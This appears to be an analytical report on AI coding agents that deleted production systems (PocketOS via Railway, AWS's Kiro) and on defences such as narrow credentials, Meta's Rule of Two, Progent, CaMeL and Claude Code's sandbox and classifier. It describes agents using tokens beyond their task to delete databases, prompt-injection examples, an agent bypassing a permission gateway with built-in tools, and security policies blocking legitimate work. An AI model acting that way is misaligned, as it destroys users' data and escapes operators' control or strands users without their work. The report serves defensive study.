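Jer Crane wrote that post after Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate testing environment. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

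The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in the account. The agent sent one request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire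 database gets their data* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question. Replit's agent had been wrong about something much easier to check. The rule that Crane's agent quoted is more informative, because it prohibited only destructive git commands, which alter a program's saved history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is far more harmful but isn't a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it.

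Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. His account contradicts Crane on environments, but Crane seems to be right about operations, because Abdelwahab lists no token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. He does say that apps that connect through a separate login system can have more detailed permissions.

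Their accounts of the backups also differ. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Either way, PocketOS could not recover its recent data without help from Railway's staff.

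Customers shouldn't plan on that help. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday. Another customer's volume was deleted on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for deletion requests from software. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make the scope of each token clearer.

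### Amazon's disputed outage

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let its Kiro coding agent make changes. Reuters, relaying the newspaper's account, said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

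Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon reported no effect on storage or databases. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

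The newspaper reported a second incident. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two explanations of the December outage can both be true. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment, and the engineer's broad permissions let it do so. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same thing, but that doesn't show that a person would have. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common. Amazon didn't support these statements with error rates for engineers working with and without agents. It also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in AI tools not being blamed.

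Amazon said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. That review would apply to a careless engineer as much as to an agent, so the dispute makes little difference to the remedy.

### What would have prevented the harm

Narrower credentials would have been the most reliable of the safeguards the three companies adopted or could have adopted. Peer approval could also have prevented the harm in every case, though at PocketOS only if Railway had enforced it. The AWS column is less certain than the others because Amazon has published little about what happened.

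| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Prevented it | No help, since staging was already separate | Little help if the agent had to repair a live service |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Prevented it | Prevented it | Probably prevented it |
| Delayed deletion | Limited it, if the delay covered individual records | Limited it to a short outage | Perhaps shortened the outage |
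| Backups under another credential | Limited it | Limited it to the data since the last backup | Little help, since no data loss was reported |
| Peer approval before deletion | Probably prevented it | Prevented it only if Railway enforced it | Probably prevented it |

Separate databases would have kept Replit's agent away from the live records, as long as it held no credential for the live database. But somebody then has to carry changes from one database to the other. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing one database had made changes simpler. Replit now copies most structural changes automatically when a user publishes an app, but some features, such as triggers and stored procedures, need separate handling.

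This copying also leaves the agent a way to change live data. If the agent deletes a column in development, Replit deletes it from the production database when the app is published, normally along with any customer data stored there. A user who can't read a list of database changes is unlikely to notice.

Separate environments did not protect PocketOS, because the token worked in both. Agents also still confuse test and production environments. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

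PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else, or one that expired an hour after somebody finished changing them, so that it no longer worked when the agent found it. A token limited to staging would have protected the database but could not have managed the live service's domains, and one limited to production could still have deleted the volume, according to Abdelwahab's description.

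Narrow tokens take time to set up, and work stops whenever one turns out to be too narrow or has expired. Railway offers a connection for AI tools that reduces these problems. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the AI tool may reach, and Railway issues a short-lived token that the user doesn't have to store in a file. The connection gives an agent a fixed set of tools. The agent can't invent new ones, but it can misuse any that change something, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

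AWS could have given Kiro its own role instead of the engineer's permissions, and allowed that role to repair the service but not to delete its environment. The engineer would then have had to step in for any repair that required a deletion.

Delayed deletion requires much less foresight, because the owner doesn't need to predict which deletions will be mistakes. PocketOS noticed the loss within minutes, so with a delay it could have undone the deletion that Friday afternoon. But a 48-hour delay is too short if an agent deletes something on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, when the data is already gone.

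The delay also covers only the kinds of deletion its designers anticipated. Railway's delay applies when somebody deletes a whole volume, but an agent with the database's password could empty every table without deleting the volume. Replit's seven-day retention of deleted databases has the same gap, so Lemkin might still have needed the rollback. At AWS, a delay would have helped only if the engineers could switch the old environment back on faster than they could rebuild it.

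Delaying deletion routinely adds costs, mostly for storage. Companies that create and delete many test databases will pay to keep each one a little longer, and those that have promised to erase a customer's data have to allow for the delay when meeting their deadline.

Backups protect against more kinds of damage, including emptied tables, but they don't include changes made since the last copy. Railway's *Backups* describes a daily schedule that keeps each copy for six days. If PocketOS had kept daily copies that its token could not delete, it would have lost at most about a day of reservations. Instead, it lost three months of them until Railway recovered the data.

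To get that protection, a company can have a separate service copy the database to storage at another provider, using a credential that is not on the developers' machines. The company then has to pay for the storage, protect a second copy of its customers' data, and practise restoring the database, since both Lemkin and Crane learned how recovery worked only after they needed it.

Peer approval would probably have stopped Replit's agent, since almost anyone would question a deletion during a freeze. But Lemkin was using the tool to build an app without a developer, and a small company may have nobody qualified to approve a database command.

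At PocketOS, an approval rule in the code editor would have helped only if it covered every command the agent could run. Railway could have enforced approval more reliably by holding the request until a person confirmed it on another device, as Crane now recommends. But the agent's request contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that the volume held the live database, so somebody who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Railway would also need to display the name of the service that used the volume and say that it was in production.

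Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent already holds destructive changes for the user to review. However, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. The report is unverified, and the customer may have accepted the change without understanding it. A colleague who had not been struggling with the error might have checked the deletion more carefully.

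Amazon's peer review covers "production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's permission to log in. Reviewing each change would slow every repair. Approving logins would take a few minutes per session, but a colleague who approved an engineer's access in December might never have seen Kiro's plan to delete the environment.

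## Meta's Rule of Two and permissions enforced by software

Narrower credentials would have stopped the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but somebody first has to decide what access an agent can do without. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, gives developers a simple rule for deciding. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
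- B: the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state, for example by making a payment, or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties. A new session begins when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run on its own, and a person has to approve its actions unless the developer has another reliable way to check them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

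Meta took inspiration for its Rule of Two from a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser, and from the programmer Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of agent abilities. Despite its name, the rule is unrelated to the two-person rule.

### An email assistant under each pair

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarizes new mail, looks things up in the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack, but each removal has a different drawback for the user.

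| Properties kept | What the developer restricts | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from anyone new, and replies to it |
| A and C | Email-Bot cannot reach the real inbox or other private data | Any answer that draws on past correspondence |
| A and B | Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Unattended replies to anyone new |

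If the retailer used Email-Bot for customer service, the first option would make the bot ignore every new customer. It would also fail if a trusted supplier forwarded an email that contained a planted instruction. The second option would be of little use as an email assistant, and Meta suggests it for a test environment. The third is the most useful, but approving hundreds of drafts can cause approval fatigue, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

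The version that limits recipients restricts property C without removing it, because Email-Bot can still send mail. An injected instruction could make the bot send a colleague a false request for payment. Whether an agent has two properties or three can depend on how much the developer trusts the people on a list.

An agent can also switch pairs during a session. Meta describes an agent that searches the web first and gains access to internal systems only after the developer's software has turned off its ability to communicate. The agent then can't send the internal data out, even if it picked up planted text on the web telling it to.

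### Harm without an attacker

Replit's agent appears to have complied with the Rule of Two when it deleted the records. It had access to live data (property B) and could change it (property C), but nobody has reported that it read anything from an untrusted source. The PocketOS agent also seems to have had only properties B and C when it guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment.

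One of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure with few human approvals and has access to some production systems. Meta allows this if the developer filters out data from untrusted authors. The filter reduces the risk of prompt injection, but an agent that misunderstands its task can still delete a database.

Meta says that the rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the accompanying diagram as nevertheless labeling every pair of properties "Safe".

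The retailer can use the rule to check quickly whether a stranger's text could reach an agent with powerful tools. But it needs permissions for individual actions to stop its agent from deleting the wrong customers' records.

### Checking each tool call

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether it is allowed. They argue that software should authorize each tool call as it occurs, because that is when a model's text turns into an action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions an agent may take.

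Progent is one program that makes this check. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place it between the agent and its tools, where it compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, a policy for the retailer's deletion could read:

```
allow count_customers
    when last_order_before == "2019-10-01"

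allow delete_customers
    when last_order_before == "2019-10-01"
     and max_rows <= 40000

forbid delete_customers
    when max_rows > 40000
    instead: ask the user

allow send_email
    when to == "records@retailer.example"

block every other call and return an error to the agent
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first. If the agent asks to delete up to 400,000 customers, Progent refers the decision to the employee under the third rule. If the agent asks to delete everyone who has ordered nothing since 2025, no rule matches and Progent blocks the call. It also blocks attempts to delete the backups or to email the customer table to an address in a planted note. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else, but repeating the same call under the same policy always produces the same result.

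These rules check a call's arguments but not its effects, so the deletion tool itself has to stop if more than 40,000 rows match. If the agent had one tool that could run any database command, the policy would have to detect dangerous commands from their text, which is much harder. The policy also doesn't restrict the body of an email, so the agent could still send the whole table to the records department.

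By default, a language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The request may not contain enough information to show which permissions the agent will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read those emails and to post.

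The model can propose a new policy after reading a tool's output, but that output may contain an attacker's text. A separate program, called a solver, therefore uses exact logic to compare the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, by default, a person has to approve it. For example, an injected instruction might persuade the model to request permission to email a stranger, but the agent cannot get that permission without approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

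### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where the values in a tool call came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
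2. The quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs. It cannot give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each tool call, software checks these labels against a security policy.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to email a sales report to the retailer's accountant, whose address is in a shared document. The program reads the document, extracts the address and sends the report. If somebody has added an instruction to the document to delete all the reports, the program won't delete them, because it has no deletion step.

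An attacker could also replace the accountant's address with their own. The program would then run as planned but send the report to the attacker, so separating the two models would not help. But the labels show that the address came from a document outsiders can edit and that only staff and the accountant may read the report. A policy can use these labels to block the email.

Progent could stop the same email if its policy listed the accountant's real address, but somebody would have to know the address beforehand. CaMeL needs a policy about which sources to trust, and the retailer could reuse that policy for other recipients.

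### Benchmark results for Progent and CaMeL

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office files. Each test pairs a user's task with a planted instruction. Researchers report the share of user tasks the agent completes and the share of planted instructions it carries out, called the attack success rate.

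Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

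In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every expansion. The results therefore show that GPT-4o wrote good policies, but are weaker evidence of how much the approval step adds. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, attack success fell to zero.

Smaller models do much worse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 downloadable models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters), on 97 user tasks without attacks and 949 pairs of a task and a planted instruction. Each model also wrote the policies or programs for its own defence. CapLite is Xu and colleagues' own system.

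| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies often pay by the token. CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent and completed fewer than half as many tasks when there was no attack.

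The two systems failed in different ways. The models wrote Progent policies that allowed attacks on 14 of the 15 models, but also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. With CaMeL, a poorly written program usually did not run, and one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of tests. So CaMeL remained secure even with weak models, but the user often got nothing done.

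Better models may solve only part of this problem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. Xu and colleagues' results partly support this. Within the Gemma-4 family, the share of tests without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. But larger models were also easier to mislead. With Progent, attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest.

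Progent reduced task completion less in tests on commercially hosted models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five of these models, all cheaper versions in their makers' ranges. When there was no attack, Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lowered task completion the most on four of the five models.

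Ma and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the defence. PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognize injected text, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The figure was 7.7% with Progent and 52.4% with no defence. An attacker can reword an instruction until a classifier accepts it, but rewording does not change which tools a permission policy allows.

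The PIGuard classifier did worst when the user let outside material determine what the agent should do, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Adaptive attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time in these cases. Progent kept attack success at 11% or lower for every type of request, often because its policies for such vague tasks allowed only reading. Those policies also stop the agent from doing anything on the list that requires more than reading.

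Other 2026 tests found smaller security gains or larger drops in task completion. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested shell-level adaptations of Progent and CaMeL and found no clear drop in attack success. Its version of Progent also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. The paper's conclusions apply only to these adaptations.

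A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent did nothing. According to *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL allowed no successful attacks in AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, but the agent completed no tasks under attack. Without a defence, it completed 35.36%.

CaMeL took 212 seconds per task in that test, compared with 53.5 seconds for the undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found a larger gap on AgentDojo, where CaMeL was roughly ten to a hundred times slower than the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing a program, running it in a restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors and making extra model calls. The permission check itself can be almost instant. The gateway that Kodathala (2026) tested on a separate computer in *aiAuthZ* added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

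How much these drawbacks matter depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. Over a million tasks, the results for Xu and colleagues' models imply that Progent would stop about 118 attacks but also prevent the agent from completing about 156,000 harmless tasks that it would have completed undefended. That is roughly 1,300 lost tasks for each attack stopped. For GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' figures imply at most about 160 lost tasks per attack stopped. The retailer might accept either number if an attack could destroy or expose its customer database and somebody could do each lost task by hand in a few minutes. It probably would not accept either for an agent that only drafts product descriptions.

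### When the tool is right but the amount is wrong

Many of these attacks try to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, and such attacks are the easiest for a policy to block. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) introduces 90 cases in which the attacker instead changes the result of the task the user requested.

In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes an invented rule that adds a $175 repair cost, for a total of $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund, and the buyer is the right recipient, so a policy that checks only the tool and the recipient allows the inflated payment.

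Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a tool policy. A better policy could require the refund to match the order record, but its author would have to anticipate that an attacker might change the amount. CaMeL can enforce such a requirement because it tracks where data comes from. To test it, Zhang and colleagues had to write the policies themselves and decide which fields in each tool's output to trust.

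### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to do the same work for each of the retailer's tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on complete and correct policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Gekker and colleagues also warn that managing agents' permissions within existing frameworks could take people a lot of time. If the retailer gave its agent 200 different tasks a day and an employee spent five minutes writing a policy for each, the policies would take almost 17 hours of work a day.

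A model can write the policies much faster, but Xu and colleagues' tests show what happens when the model isn't good enough. Their alternative, CapLite, uses fixed rules. The agent must choose all its changes before it reads any outside material, and every recipient, amount and destination must appear in the user's request. An instruction to pay a supplier €500 can go through, but one to pay the bill in a particular file needs confirmation because the amount is in the file. Nobody answered the confirmation requests in the tests, so Xu and colleagues counted them as failures, but they made up only 8–12% of the total. More often, the model's plan left out a necessary change.

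The retailer could combine these approaches. Progent supports permanent rules that a task's own policy cannot override, so an administrator could write one rule against deleting backups and let a model write the narrower rules for each task.

The administrator also has to make sure the agent can't bypass the check. Kodathala found that when an agent's built-in file, web and command-line tools stayed enabled, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway.

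### When the software refuses a legitimate task

Even a good policy will sometimes block something the user wants. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. That payment counts as one failed task in the benchmark, though a real customer might have to pay a late fee because of it.

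*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that authorization systems shift this kind of cost to the user. In its example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant takes the flat off the market by paying a holding deposit, which the user will lose if the application is not completed. The letting agency's AI agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The user had agreed to share only the required documents, so a security monitor stops the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and gets only an error message.

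A person applying for the flat would also lose the deposit by refusing. But Bhatia and Neuman argue that a person could negotiate, complain to a manager or decide that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor makes that choice without asking.

They propose attaching a remedy to each permission. Suppose the retailer's agent closes the online shop for maintenance and the policy then blocks the agent from reopening it. If the permission to close the shop also includes permission to reopen it, the retailer does not lose a night's sales. The remedy has to be passed along with the permission because an agent at another company may never have seen the original plan.

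No remedy can recover the rental deposit, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops. This seems fair, but a dishonest agency could wait until the user has paid and then demand the extra data, knowing that the user will lose money by refusing. The user may also be asleep when the request arrives, or may have seen so many warnings that they approve it without reading.

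Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that reliable remedies would make developers less careful about what their agents do, though they have not measured this effect. They propose that every reversal count against the reputation of the agent that caused it.

For some jobs, the retailer could avoid the problem by checking the permissions for every planned step before the agent does anything it cannot undo. This would catch an expired permission before the agent paid a deposit, but not a new demand made after the payment.

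## Claude Code: human approval, a sandbox and a classifier compared

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own computer. Its first safeguard was a prompt for the user to approve each action. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025 and a learned classifier in March 2026. It has published figures on all three safeguards, including results from a test in which people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

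Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which the company's own agents caused trouble. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager, meaning they tried to help but did more than the user intended.

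### Approving 97% of requests

In manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but stops before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or use the network. It shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. A developer who works with the agent all day may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts.

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the commands they were asked to review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. These figures don't measure how often people miss a dangerous command, because most of the commands were probably harmless. If all of them had been, a perfect reviewer would have approved 100%. Measuring the miss rate requires showing people dangerous commands and counting how many they approve.

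Users are much pickier about the agent's plans for whole jobs, rejecting 39% of them, which suggests that they do read when there is something worth deciding. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of care.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost anything, because they cover every program in a language such as Python. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A company that relies on manual approval may therefore have developers who rarely see a prompt.

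### A sandbox that removed 84% of the prompts

The sandbox replaces most of the questions with fixed limits. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the checkout page. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder. The commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on to approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

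These limits also cover any script or program that a command starts, so the operating system would stop fix_checkout.sh from sending card details to an unapproved server even if nobody had read the script.

The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent could send out a private key if the network were open. With no limit on files, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

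Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer has to ask before acting within the sandbox's limits. This figure measures only interruptions, and Anthropic gives no count of harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and a job that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The built-in sandbox is the easiest to set up, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, it restricts only shell commands, not Claude Code's own file tools or the add-on servers that connect it to other services. Restricting those as well requires running the whole program inside an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, which Anthropic advises for unattended work.

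For sessions that run on its own servers, Anthropic also keeps credentials such as the user's GitHub token out of the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch and only then attaches the token.

### What the classifier receives

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier as a middle path between approving everything by hand and turning the checks off. In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

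1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier copies.
2. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material again, reasons through it and makes the final decision.
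4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier is a language model that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now normally runs on Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier commands.

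Removing the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. Removing the results prevents instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier, though they still reach the agent. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it finds what looks like a planted instruction.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When the classifier also received the agent's explanations and the results, it did worse on the company's test of overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

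Missing information can also prevent the classifier from catching mistakes. At the retailer, the classifier could detect that a deletion command uses the date a customer joined instead of the date of the last order. But it does not receive the earlier query result of 40,000 customers, and it can't determine whether the database is the live one unless the command or the employee's message shows this. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with job numbers. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

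Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The default rules also require it to block mass deletions, searches for credentials that might work, and changes to shared systems that the user did not request. The PocketOS agent did something close to this when it used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume nobody had mentioned. That agent was running in Cursor, so Anthropic's classifier never reviewed its actions.

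Users can add limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload code until the user lifts the ban. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this can fail in a long session, because Claude Code shortens old conversations and may drop the message containing the ban. For users who need a guarantee, as Jason Lemkin did for his code freeze at Replit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode.

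### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

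The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

Suppose 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones. At the rates for both stages, the classifier would stop 83 of the harmful actions, let 17 through and raise about 400 false alarms. Reviewing those false alarms at five minutes each would take a person about 33 hours. In auto mode, the agent responds to most of them by trying something else, so they take up much less of people's time.

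If Claude Code kept the stricter first stage and accepted its 8.5% rate of false alarms, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions. Claude Code would then start asking the user for approval again.

The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those might be harder or easier for the classifier to detect.

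Anthropic called auto mode, which uses the classifier, an improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic was comparing the classifier with how people actually behave. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

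Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then had the classifier judge the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

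| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

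The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could have another explanation. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Even testers who had answered few prompts approved five out of six commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

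### What the testers would add to the classifier

If a company that already uses the classifier also asked a person to approve commands, the share of dangerous commands caught would rise from 89.0% to 90.5%, assuming the two checks miss commands independently. The classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%, so both would miss 0.110 × 0.864, or 9.5%.

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they caught only six. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The testers' misses overlapped with the classifier's, as the misses of two AI reviewers do, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

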